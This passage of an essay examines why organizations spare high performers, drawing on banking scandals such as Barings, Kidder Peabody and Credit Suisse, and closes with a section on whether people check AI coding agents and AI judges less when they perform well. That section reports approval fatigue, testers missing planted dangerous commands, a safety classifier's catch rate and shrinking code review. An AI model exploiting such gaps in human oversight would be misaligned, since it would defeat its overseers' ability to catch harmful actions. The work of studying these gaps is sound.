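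This argument against sparing stars seems strong, but it applies only where stars are worth fairly little. According to HR Dive, all the workers in the study were hourly staff in front-line service jobs. Such workers don't bring in a third of the revenue or take a list of clients with them when they leave. A worker who did the same damage would be profitable to keep if he were worth more than about 2.4 times as much as the study's top 1%, and an adviser with a billion dollars of clients' money is worth far more than that. However, a star adviser can also do much more damage than a call-centre worker.

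The study identifies toxic workers by their dismissal, so it counts offenders whose managers protected them from dismissal as ordinary employees. If managers protected their most productive offenders, the true link between output and misconduct would be stronger than it appears in the data.

Minor told WFDD, an American public radio station, that many managers focus on productivity but should judge workers on several dimensions. If he is right, some leniency that looks like self-interest comes from managers misjudging their own interests. A manager may know that Ruth cheats and keep her for her sales, without considering how much the company loses when colleagues resign because of her.

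### Forgiveness without misjudgement or gain

In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that people build up "idiosyncrasy credit" with a group. They earn it by being good at what the group does and by following its norms, and they spend it when they break a norm. A member with plenty of credit can do things that would get a newcomer expelled. In an experiment he published two years later, a participant secretly working for him gave a group good advice but broke its agreed procedures. He had more influence if he followed the procedures at first than if he broke them from the start.

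On this account, Ruth's colleagues may think she cheated and also feel that she has earned some latitude. They can tolerate the cheating without misjudging her or receiving a share of her commission. Each false claim should use up some of her credit, so they should be less patient with the fourth than with the first. But a self-interested manager would also become stricter if the earlier claims convinced him that she would keep cheating, so we couldn't tell from this pattern alone which explanation was right.

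Hollander's experiment measured influence rather than punishment, and the violation it studied, ignoring a procedure, is much milder than stealing. So idiosyncrasy credit seems to explain why nobody minds when a high performer skips a meeting better than it explains why she keeps her job after fraud.

A related idea is moral licensing, in which a good deed makes a later bad one seem more acceptable. People can license others as well as themselves. In experiments published in 2010, Effron and Monin asked participants to judge someone who had done something good and then something questionable. When the offence was blatant, the good deed helped only if it was in a different area from the offence. A man who had fought drug use among teenagers received some forgiveness for sexual harassment, but a man who had campaigned against sexual harassment did not, because he looked like a hypocrite.

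When it was unclear whether a person's behaviour was harassment, having worked against either harassment or drug use helped that person, but in different ways. Campaigning against harassment changed how participants interpreted the behaviour, much as the halo effect would. Work against drug use made participants more forgiving without changing their view of what had happened. So moral licensing involves misjudgement in some cases and not in others.

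This research is hard to apply to Ruth because selling equipment isn't a good deed in the usual sense. Her colleagues might see it as one if her sales had saved their jobs in a bad year. Otherwise, the research would be more relevant to leniency toward a generous donor or a respected doctor than toward a salesperson.

In 2013, Bhattacharjee, Berman and Reed described a third process, moral decoupling, in their research on consumers who continue to support athletes and other public figures after a scandal. Some consumers rationalize by persuading themselves that the offence wasn't so bad. Others decouple, condemning the offence but judging the person's performance separately. A golf fan might say that a champion behaved disgracefully to his wife and is still the best player in the world. People found decoupling easier to defend than rationalizing because it didn't require them to excuse the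 offence.

Decoupling is harder when the offence affects the performance. A fan can separate an athlete's medals from her tax evasion more easily than from her steroid use. Ruth's manager could say that the hotel claim has nothing to do with her selling, but he couldn't say that if she had invented the sales. Unlike a fan, he also has a duty to act on the offence. He can admire her as a salesperson and still dismiss her, so decoupling explains why he still thinks highly of her work better than it explains why he lets her off.

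### How to tell the explanations apart

If self-interest explains leniency, it should vary with what the overseer would lose. A halo would sway even an outside auditor who knew Ruth's record. But auditors favouring stars would not prove a halo, because idiosyncrasy credit, licensing and decoupling could also affect people with nothing at stake. Researchers would need to ask auditors both what they thought had happened and what they wanted to do about it.

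| Explanation | Does someone with nothing to lose also spare the star? | Does the overseer think the star less guilty? | Does clear proof remove the leniency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | No | Not necessarily | No |
| Halo effect | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Idiosyncrasy credit | Yes, within the group | No | No |
| Moral licensing | Yes | Sometimes | Partly |
| Moral decoupling | Yes | No | No |

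An experiment could test several of these predictions together. Participants would read about a false claim by either a star or an average employee. The researchers would randomly decide whether each participant's payment depended on keeping that employee, and whether the evidence was a vague receipt or a signed confession. Participants would estimate the chance that the claim was deliberate and choose a punishment. If the star got milder punishment only from participants with money at stake, that would support self-interest. If participants without money at stake also spared the star, but only when the evidence was vague, that would support a halo.

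No study described so far has this design, but several contain parts of it. The Broker Protocol changed the stakes without changing the facts about each adviser, and the apparent fall in dismissals favours the self-interest explanation. Fragale and colleagues' observers had nothing to lose, but the offenders they judged differed in status rather than performance. Ilgen, Mitchell and Frederickson found in *Poor Performers* that supervisors' responses to subordinates varied with how much the people involved depended on one another, as well as with the subordinate's performance, but they studied poor work rather than misconduct.

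The experiment would also help with the hardest case, in which self-interest causes the misjudgement. A manager who needs Ruth's sales may give her the benefit of the doubt without realizing why, and sincerely describe his decision as trust. If participants who were paid to keep the star also rated the vague receipt as more innocent, the money would have changed their beliefs.

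## What have supervisors said about failing to challenge their best performers?

In three well-documented banking scandals, the supervisors who explained why they hadn't challenged a star performer mostly said that they had believed in the star's profits or thought someone else was in charge. None admitted to suspecting fraud and keeping quiet to protect the income, though investigators and colleagues suggested that the profits had discouraged questions. The firms' actions before each scandal broke are better evidence than the testimony, and some of them do look like deference to a star.

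### A client manager with years of recorded breaches

The case most like Ruth's comes from Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank. FINMA (2018), the Swiss financial regulator, investigated how the bank had handled one important client and that client's manager. The manager was very successful, measured by how much money his clients kept at the bank. He had also repeatedly broken the bank's compliance rules over several years, and the bank had recorded the breaches.

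Credit Suisse did not discipline a top performer promptly or proportionately, and instead gave him high pay and positive appraisals. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, concluded that his supervision was inadequate because of his special status.

FINMA did not name the manager. WealthBriefing's *Compliance Corner* (2021) identifies him as Patrice Lescaudron, who received a five-year prison sentence in 2018 for fraud and forgery. He admitted cutting and pasting clients' signatures to divert their money and bet on shares without their knowledge. A Geneva court put the losses at more than $150 million. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the bank had overlooked warnings about him for years.

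The bank was lenient with him at two of the four points of oversight, monitoring and punishment. The failure to punish him is better evidence of motive, because supervisors who had never heard of any breaches might simply have trusted him. His breaches were on file, so whoever read the file can't easily claim ignorance. A halo effect is still possible, because if the breaches looked like sloppy paperwork, someone who admired him could have blamed them on a busy man's carelessness.

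FINMA published no explanation from the supervisors, so we can't tell whether they thought he was honest or just wanted to keep his clients. It found that the bank had allocated responsibilities badly. The people who recorded the breaches may not have set his pay.

### A trader whose profits were the fraud

The Credit Suisse manager broke rules while bringing in a lot of business. Joseph Jett, who traded US government bonds at the New York brokerage Kidder, Peabody & Co., only appeared to be a star, because most of his profits did not exist.

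Kidder hired Jett in July 1991, after two other firms had let him go. He began badly, and his supervisor, Melvin Mullin, gave him a negative review that October. According to *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (2004), a decision by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Jett then began to exploit a flaw in the firm's software. When he entered an instruction to exchange bonds with the government at a future date, the software treated the exchange as a trade and immediately credited him with a profit. The profit shrank to nothing by the date of the exchange, so he kept entering more and larger exchanges to replace it.

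The figures below come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (1998), an earlier decision by one of the commission's judges.

| Period | Profit Jett reported | What Kidder did |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 1991 | $0.8 million | Paid a $5,000 bonus |
| 1992 | $32.5 million | Doubled his salary, promoted him and paid a $2.1 million bonus |
| 1993 | $150.7 million | Made him head of the government bond desk, paid a $9.3 million bonus and named him Man of the Year |
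| January–March 1994 | $80.1 million | Examined his trading more closely, then fired him in April |

Eight months after the bad review, Mullin called Jett one of the best in the business at his kind of trading. Edward Cerullo, who became Jett's direct supervisor in 1993 and oversaw more than 700 other people, recommended Jett for the Man of the Year award. Cerullo also approved trading limits for Jett higher than the firm's guidelines for other traders. This is one of the few direct comparisons with colleagues in these cases, though a firm can have good reasons to let a successful trader take larger positions.

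Kidder commissioned an investigation led by Gary Lynch, a former head of enforcement at the SEC. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported his finding that Jett's superiors repeatedly gave his trading records only a glance, and could have detected the fraud by checking basic details such as the dates. The SEC judge found that there was no economic reason to enter one of these exchanges more than a day ahead, yet in November 1992 Jett entered one 203 days ahead. By the end of July 1993, his instructions called for Kidder to deliver more of one security than existed. Mullin was better placed than most managers to understand the records, since he had helped design the software.

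Colleagues and supervisors did ask Jett where the profits came from. He falsely told them that he was exploiting small price differences and earning money on a growing volume of customers' trades. They asked the right question but accepted his own answer. Ruth's manager would make the same mistake if he asked her whether her guests at the hotel had been clients and then didn't call the hotel.

Lynch found that people had answered questions about the profits incorrectly, ignored them or evaded them. According to CNN Money (1994), he cited Jett's importance to Kidder's profits as an important reason. An unnamed employee told The Independent, "Nobody wants to ask questions when people are making money." Both statements suggest self-interest, but neither comes from Mullin or Cerullo.

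Jett gave a third account, in which his supervisors knew what he was doing and approved. If true, this would make Kidder a clear case of managers sparing a star for profit, but it was his defence against a fraud charge, and the SEC rejected it after reviewing the evidence itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators Ready to File Charges Against Jett*, Lynch said that no documents supported the idea that anyone knew about the false profits before March 1994. Jett claimed that his supervisors had told him to run a huge trading scheme in September 1993 to make the firm's balance sheet look smaller, but Lynch found that he had already built up millions of dollars in false profits by then.

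Both supervisors settled with the SEC. The SEC charged Mullin, whom Kidder had also fired, with failing to supervise Jett reasonably. He accepted a three-month suspension from the industry, another three months without a supervisory role and a $25,000 penalty, according to the SEC. Regulators can therefore punish a supervisor for inadequate oversight without proving that he knew about the misconduct.

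### Why Barings kept sending money

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of Nick Leeson's trading losses in Singapore. Leeson was betting on Japanese markets and hiding his losses in a secret account, while his superiors believed he was one of the bank's star traders. His approved job was arbitrage. When the same contract had slightly different prices in Osaka and Singapore, he was supposed to buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one at the same time, which carries little risk.

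The Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of an official inquiry in July 1995 as *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank*. *Not Just One Man*, a chapter about the collapse, quotes the inquiry's witnesses at length. According to the chapter, Leeson's bosses thought he had made $46 million in 1994 and proposed a $720,000 bonus, when he had actually lost $296 million.

The bank's leaders knew they were reporting very large profits from a nearly riskless business. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". Andrew Tuckey, his deputy, recalled discussing in general terms whether the profits would last: "if we can do it, can't somebody else do it?" Tuckey was worried about protecting the business from competitors, but the same question could have led him to wonder why larger rivals weren't already making that money.

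Ron Baker and Mary Walz, two senior managers above Leeson, said they had thought the profits came from good communication between offices and a large flow of client orders. The inquiry took this as a sign that they did not understand the business. The Independent's *Norris* reports that Peter Norris, the former head of investment banking, admitted to a parliamentary committee that none of the main board's members had known how derivatives worked (contracts, such as Leeson's, whose value depends on the price of something else).

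The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that, in the board's view, managers should have found the profits "abnormal and questionable" (Hansard, 1995). Results that are too good for the job can be evidence against a star, even if fraud is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one arbitrage trader in a thousand fakes profits, that half of the fakers report profits as large as Leeson's, and that only one honest trader in ten thousand earns that much. Among a million traders, 500 fakers and about 100 honest traders would report such profits, so a manager who sees them should think fraud five times as likely as skill. This reasoning wouldn't count against Ruth if the hospitals confirmed that they had placed and paid for her orders.

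Some of the staff who handled the money noticed a problem. The Singapore office kept asking for cash to cover deposits on its trades, and from November 1994 it usually asked for a round sum split equally between the bank's own trades and its clients' trades. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, told the inquiry that this was too much of a coincidence and made him distrust the information, but he had "put it down to poor book-keeping". Brenda Granger, who managed settlements, remembered colleagues joking that they should send somebody's mother to run the Singapore department because Leeson was so busy.

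Hawes visited Singapore twice in February 1995, partly because of the odd requests, but Barings sent another $835 million in January and February. A British High Court judge later found that managers funded Leeson "without any serious attempt" to find out why he needed the money, according to BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings*.

Hawes's explanation does not fit a simple halo account well. If Leeson's profits had given Hawes a high opinion of him in general, we would expect Hawes to have thought the Singapore office was well run. He thought it was sloppy but still did not suspect fraud. Granger's joke fits a halo better, since in it the bad records are a side effect of Leeson's success. But people can also miss a fraud because they have never seen one, and because wrong figures usually have an ordinary explanation.

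### When nobody is in charge of the star

Several of Leeson's supervisors denied that supervising him was their job. Barings' overseas managers reported both to a local boss and to the head of their line of business, who was usually at headquarters. James Bax and Simon Jones, who managed the region from Singapore, told the inquiry that they had not felt responsible for Leeson's operations. Bax thought Leeson answered to Baker or Walz for his trading. Walz thought Fernando Gueler in Tokyo was in charge of Leeson's daily trading, but Gueler said Baker had told him in October 1994 that Leeson would report to London.

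An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that, as Leeson's trading volumes shot up, "we were very concerned about supervision". According to the newspaper, supervision then moved from Tokyo to a London department with far less experience of what he traded.

Confused reporting lines would protect an average employee too, so they amount to star immunity only if nobody fixes them because the star is successful. *Not Just One Man* suggests this happened at Barings, arguing that senior managers did not want to probe too deeply into a profitable area. This is the chapter's judgement of their motives, which the managers did not admit to.

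The bank's response to its own auditors is more informative, because they raised the problem months before the collapse. In August 1994 they reported that Leeson was running both the trading desk and the office that recorded its trades, which they called "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended removing four of his duties, including supervising the records office and signing cheques. Jones told them that Leeson would give these up immediately, but Leeson kept all four, and no senior manager in London checked whether he had stopped.

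Even this has an explanation unrelated to Leeson's stardom. The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the records office, and senior managers replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. A bank reluctant to pay for another employee might also leave an average trader in charge of his own records.

Managers' handling of two later problems is harder to excuse. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to complain about Leeson's secret account, which it thought belonged to a customer. Jones let Leeson draft the reply. A few weeks later the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand asked about $83 million that Barings seemed to be owed. Either Leeson had arranged an unauthorized deal or someone had sent a large payment to the wrong place. Nobody reprimanded him for an unauthorized deal, and *Not Just One Man* finds no record that managers took steps to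 prevent another.

### What supervisors admitted and what others said about them

In the accounts from Barings and Kidder, supervisors described themselves as deceived or not responsible. It was other people who said the star was too profitable to question.

| Explanation | What supervisors said about themselves | What others said about them |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the star | Baring, Tuckey, Baker and Walz accepted the profits as real | The SEC found that Jett had deceived his firm |
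| Fear of losing the star's profits | No admission | Lynch and an unnamed Kidder employee said that profits discouraged questions |
| Lack of authority | Bax, Jones, Walz and Gueler each said that someone else was responsible | FINMA found that Credit Suisse had allocated responsibilities badly |

As in the experiment by Justice and colleagues, people attributed leniency to others but not to themselves. Supervisors may have hidden an embarrassing motive, or colleagues and investigators may have been too cynical.

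Nobody in these accounts mentions fearing that Jett or Leeson would join a competitor. Lynch's explanation is about the profits Jett was already reporting. Under the Broker Protocol, by contrast, firms seemed to become more lenient with advisers once the advisers could more easily leave with their clients.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that managers, outside auditors and regulators all failed to detect Leeson's unauthorized trading for more than two years. Regulators had no bonus that depended on his results, which counts against a purely selfish explanation for the failure. But they also had much less information than his managers did, so their failure doesn't excuse the managers.

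Most of the testimony concerns the first two points of oversight. Supervisors explained why they didn't look harder at the profits, or why odd figures had seemed innocent. They said less about punishment, since people who claim not to have known of an offence have no decision to explain. Credit Suisse is the best case on punishment, but it includes no testimony. These cases provide little evidence about rehiring, so the career records of financial advisers remain the better source on that point.

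Jett and Leeson are also doubtful examples of the halo effect, because their supervisors didn't check whether the good results were real, which is a more basic mistake than inferring honesty from them. A company that trusts sales reports in general would believe a false one from an average employee as well as from a star.

### Harassment and surveys of directors

In harassment cases, the star's revenue is usually genuine. The EEOC's 2016 task force listed having high-value employees as a risk factor for harassment, and its co-chairs warned of the temptation to protect them. Barings' managers could say they had thought Leeson was making money honestly, but law firm leaders who keep a partner after several credible complaints know both what the clients are worth and what colleagues have accused the partner of doing.

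The harm also falls on different people. Leeson's losses eventually destroyed the bank, so his employer had a strong interest in discovering them. A harasser mostly harms colleagues, some of whom may resign without saying why. The firm's accounts can still look excellent for years, so self-interest could lead it to protect a harasser for longer than a trader who is secretly losing money.

However, the co-chairs described a general temptation without showing how often employers give in to it. A surgeon who brings in millions might escape punishment because of the money, or because the hospital's committee sincerely finds the accusation hard to believe. Committee members' statements would have the same weakness as the bankers' testimony, since few people would admit to putting revenue before a nurse's safety.

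Surveys cover organizations that have had no public scandal. In the consultancy EY's 2022 Global Integrity Report, 42% of board members agreed that their organizations tolerated unethical behaviour by senior or high performers, up slightly from two years earlier. Bistrong (2023), in *Research shows high performing employees are more prone to unethical mistakes*, cites the figure as evidence that leaders ignore unethical behaviour by people who are good at their jobs.

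The figure is striking because directors have a reason to deny that their own organization tolerates misconduct. But the question combined "senior" people with "high performers", so a director whose company had protected a mediocre vice-president because of rank could also agree. Bistrong makes a similar assumption when he cites the share of fraud committed by executives and upper managers and says that we typically count them among high performers.

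Agreement also doesn't establish star immunity, because a company might tolerate the same behaviour from everyone. Suppose 42% of directors say their organizations tolerate misconduct by high performers. Stars have a large advantage if only 10% would say the same about average employees, but almost none if 40% would. A useful survey would ask about both groups, and about seniority separately.

We also can't read the 42% as the share of star offenders who escape punishment, because a director who remembers one case from a decade ago would give the same answer as one who sees a case every month. EY and Bistrong, who runs an anti-bribery consultancy, both sell help with the problem. That is a reason to want someone without a financial interest to ask the same question, though it doesn't make the figure false.

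### How far can we trust the cases?

Every banking case above became public because it ended badly. Inquiries into disasters can therefore make deference look much more common than it is. If one supervisor in ten deferred to stars, and deferring made a disaster nine times as likely, half of all disasters would involve a deferential supervisor. Someone who read only the inquiries might then conclude that half of all supervisors defer.

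The same example shows that deference matters even when it is rare, if it makes disasters much more likely. But we can't get the "nine times" figure from the inquiries either, because we would need to know how often supervisors defer to stars who never cause trouble.

The witnesses also had a lot at stake. The British government brought proceedings to disqualify ten former directors of Barings companies, including Baker, from running a company. Another regulator had cleared Baker over the same events. Directors in that position had good reason to say that a clever fraudster had deceived them or that a colleague was responsible. Admitting that they hadn't wanted to lose the profits would have been far more damaging than admitting confusion. Baker also disputed his colleagues' accounts of how a suspicious transaction came to carry his name.

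Kidder paid for Lynch's investigation and had reason to prefer a finding that Jett had deceived the firm to one that its managers had joined in. But Lynch severely criticized the supervisors, which makes his findings more credible, and the SEC separately concluded that Jett's bosses had not condoned the fraud.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The equal split in Leeson's cash requests now looks like proof of invented figures, but to Hawes it was one oddity among many in a busy bank. Norris told MPs that he was describing how things felt "with hindsight". Outcome bias may also lead readers of a report on a bankrupt bank to judge its managers too harshly.

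Hindsight can't have affected what people wrote or did beforehand, so that evidence deserves more weight than anyone's later explanation. Barings' auditors objected to Leeson's powers six months before the collapse, Cerullo approved higher limits while Jett still looked brilliant, and Credit Suisse recorded its manager's breaches while continuing to praise him. But an inquiry still chooses which old documents to quote. A bank's auditors may raise hundreds of objections a year, and managers may ignore many of them without harm.

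None of the cases has a proper comparison with an average performer. To show that Leeson's profits protected him, we would need another Barings trader with ordinary results, the same control over his own records and the same warning from the auditors. Leeson's treatment would look like star immunity if managers had quickly taken away that trader's duties, but like general bad management if they had ignored that warning too. The Credit Suisse case comes closest because FINMA itself attributed the poor supervision to the manager's special status, but it did not publish details of how the bank treated anyone else.

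### What would stopping a star early look like?

Public inquiries rarely examine stars whose supervisors stopped them early. If a manager calls the hotel in Ruth's first year and deals with one false claim, the only record may be a note in her personnel file. Successful oversight is therefore much harder to find than failure, and its absence from the famous cases doesn't mean it is rare.

Leeson's losses give an idea of what earlier action would have been worth. *Not Just One Man* reproduces the inquiry's figures:

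| Period | Profit Leeson reported | Actual loss | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, until the collapse | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

Three-quarters of Barings' loss came in the last two months. If the bank had acted on the auditors' advice in the autumn of 1994, and a new head of the records office had found the secret account by the end of the year, the loss would have been at most about £208 million. That is roughly half of the bank's reported capital, so the bank might have survived. But Leeson might have hidden the account from the new head, at least for a while.

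Kidder eventually looked more closely at Jett in the first quarter of 1994, while he was still reporting record profits, so a firm can investigate a star before his results collapse. But when Kidder did so, Jett had already been inflating his profits for over two years, and the firm had to take a $210 million charge.

Taking action against someone can also be a mistake. *Not Just One Man* contrasts Barings with Metallgesellschaft, a German industrial company whose American subsidiary needed large sums in 1993 to maintain its oil contracts. The parent company thought the contracts were losing money and refused to pay more. According to the chapter, the contracts did protect the subsidiary's long-term commitments, and closing them early caused a loss. Barings' managers made the opposite mistake by funding losing bets that appeared profitable. Managers at both companies relied on apparent results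 when they should have checked what the contracts were for.

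## Do people check an AI system less when it performs well?

Software developers give AI coding tools more freedom as they gain experience with them, and at one company that adopted these tools widely, people now review a smaller share of the code. Good performance may not be the reason, because the amount of code has also grown much faster than the number of people available to read it. In the most direct test of whether people miss faults, participants approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Other studies of coding tools mostly measure how much people review rather than what they miss.

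### When is less checking justified?

People who check a reliable system less often may be showing justified trust, automation complacency or a halo effect, and all three leave the same record of skipped checks. Trust is justified when the system's record gives grounds to expect few faults in the work at hand. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less when it has been reliable so far, and it becomes a mistake when people check less than the risk warrants. A halo effect would lead someone who admires a system's skill to assume that it is also honest or safe.

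The inspection rule behind the earlier example of $40 expense checks helps to tell them apart. Checking is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance of a fault, L is the loss if the fault gets through, and c is the cost of checking. The rule assumes that a check always finds the fault. If the checker finds only a fraction d of faults, checking is worthwhile when d × p × L > c.

Suppose a programmer has read 300 routine edits by a coding assistant and found no faults. Reading an edit costs $5 of her time, and a faulty edit would cost $200 to repair, so checking pays only if more than one edit in 40 is faulty. If the true rate were 1%, she would have only about a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean edits. The rate is therefore probably below 1%, which makes the expected loss from an unread edit less than $2. Since that is less than the $5 cost of reading it, she can reasonably stop checking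 every edit.

Now the assistant proposes a command that might delete the customer database, which would cost $500,000. At $5 a check, she should read the command if the chance of disaster is above one in 100,000. She can infer very little about that chance from her 300 clean edits, because perhaps only three of them gave the assistant access to the database. A system that destroyed data half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of doing no harm on three such occasions. She would need about 300,000 clean occasions to be as confident that the rate of disaster is below one in 100,000 as she is that the error rate for edits is below 1%.

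Her trust in the edits is justified. If she also approves the database command without reading it, that is complacency if she does it out of habit, and a halo effect if she does it because she assumes such a skilled assistant would be careful with data.

### From cockpits to recruiters

In an early study of complacency in aviation, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. Constant reliability made people worse at detecting failures, but only when they had other tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. A later paper, *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, describes periodically returning control to the operator as a way to prevent complacency.

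In a more recent experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge from job applications whether candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. Some recruiters received advice from an AI that was right about 85% of the time, and others from one that was right about 75%. He told the recruiters how accurate their AI was. Those with the better AI followed its advice more often and spent less time on each application.

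The experiment tested a model that closely resembles the inspection rule. In the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, who can either follow the AI or pay a cost C to be certain of the right answer. Suppose C is 0.2. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, the recruiter does better by checking, and gets every decision right. If the AI is wrong only 15% of the time, the recruiter does better by following it, and gets 85% right. (In the full model, the AI's confidence also varies from candidate to candidate.)

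So a better AI can lead to worse decisions even though the recruiter has made no mistake. After subtracting effort, the recruiter's gain has risen from 0.80 to 0.85. The employer may still be unhappy, because it wants correct decisions and, if it pays by the hour, the recruiter's effort costs it nothing extra. As with the bonus of Ruth's manager, the person who decides how much to check doesn't bear the full consequences of a missed fault.

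The results support the model only weakly. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The gap between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a measure that also counted how confident recruiters were. Collins doubts that a new experiment would reproduce it. He also points out that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the worse one as performing "well".

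Recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, but overruling it lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. They put in less effort than the group with the worse AI, yet still trusted their own judgement too much.

### Approving an agent's actions

Much of the recent evidence concerns coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

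Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work done between one user message and the next.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but counting interruptions doesn't measure how many faults people miss. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who no longer approves actions in advance also has more reason to interrupt later. People who were unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it long before session 750, so some of the growth in trust may be due only to their leaving.

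Some of the extra freedom looks justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people with more expertise in a subject handed over more work per instruction and succeeded more often.

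However, an average success rate mostly reflects routine work. Anthropic sampled actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% of them, or one in 125, appeared irreversible. A user could easily approve a hundred actions before seeing one that can't be undone.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one request in a hundred were dangerous. To measure missed faults, the company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

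This is good evidence that people miss dangerous actions and get worse at catching them as a session goes on. It doesn't show that the agent's good performance caused the decline. After 50 requests, testers had seen more good behaviour, but they were also more tired and more used to clicking "approve". Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem "approval fatigue". To isolate complacency, researchers would have to vary how many mistakes the agent had made earlier while keeping the number of requests the same. The testers were also working in a test environment, and might have been more careful with their own files.

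Whatever its cause, inattention makes a check less valuable. Suppose one command in 10,000 would cause the $500,000 loss. A perfect check would save $50 per command on average. A check that catches 13.6% of the harmful commands, as early in a session, would save $6.80, and one that catches 5%, as late in a session, would save $2.50. If each check costs $5, it is worth doing early but not late, even though the agent is just as dangerous. The programmer needs a better check, perhaps a fresh reviewer or an automatic one.

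Anthropic chose an automatic check called "auto mode". It uses a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The classifier and the testers both let through 110 of the 1,053 commands, or about 10%. Anthropic profits when customers let its agent work longer without interruption, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable.

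### Who reads the code?

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests at a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

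| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures may not reflect growing trust in AI, because reviewers apparently didn't go easier on the AI's work than on a person's. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were no less likely to get a human review than the others. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to a decision.

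The main cause seems to be volume. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. These figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, and that about nine times as many received no human review. Like Parasuraman's busier participants, the reviewers had to monitor a system while doing other work.

Two measures showed no rise in missed faults when there was less review. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say they can't rule out slower damage. Both measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, just as counts of detected expense fraud miss undetected fraud. They are therefore more likely to capture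 a crash, which users will report within hours, than a security hole, which may go unnoticed for years.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organizations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted ones less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Nine developers each submit ten pull requests with AI and ten without, and colleagues review 80% of each kind. A tenth developer submits 100 with AI and ten without, and colleagues review half of each kind. Overall, colleagues have reviewed 64% of the AI-assisted requests and 77% of the rest, although they treated the two kinds identically for every developer. The apparent leniency toward AI comes from lighter review of one very prolific developer, which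 is closer to star immunity for that developer than for the AI.

In the real data, the paper's "fleet operators", who run many agents, are a little like the tenth developer. Colleagues reviewed only about half of these developers' requests in early 2024, before agents were in use, and less than 30% by the end of the period. When the analysis followed the same active projects over time, the rate fell only to about 40%.

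Studies of public software projects disagree about how closely people review code written by or with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests a person wrote with AI received no explicit review before they were closed. When using AI, contributors with little previous involvement in a project got faster approval and less scrutiny than its core members, the opposite of the pattern for work without AI. A star halo can't explain that, because these contributors had no star record in the project. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than human ones, although people accepted the agents' work faster. The paper suggests that agents may get smaller, better-defined tasks, which are quicker to check.

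Less review today could also make later review worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent weakens the skills that oversight requires, so people are least prepared for the rare events in which they are needed most. In the inspection rule, d would fall over years as well as over an afternoon. The paper draws this argument from earlier research on automation and doesn't present it as a measurement of today's programmers.

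### When the reviewer is also an AI

As automated review replaces human review, it matters whether AI reviewers have halo effects too. Companies often use a language model as a judge to score another system's work against a list of criteria. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judges have agreed with people's preferences over 80% of the time on general chat tasks. This suggests that they are useful, but a judge could agree with people partly because it shares their biases.

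*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested whether a judge's high score for one quality of an essay went with high scores for others, after allowing for how good the essay really was. In the comparison planned in advance, AI judges showed more of this halo effect than human raters. But the AI judges' average exceeded the preset threshold by only 0.016, and only five of the 12 exceeded it individually.

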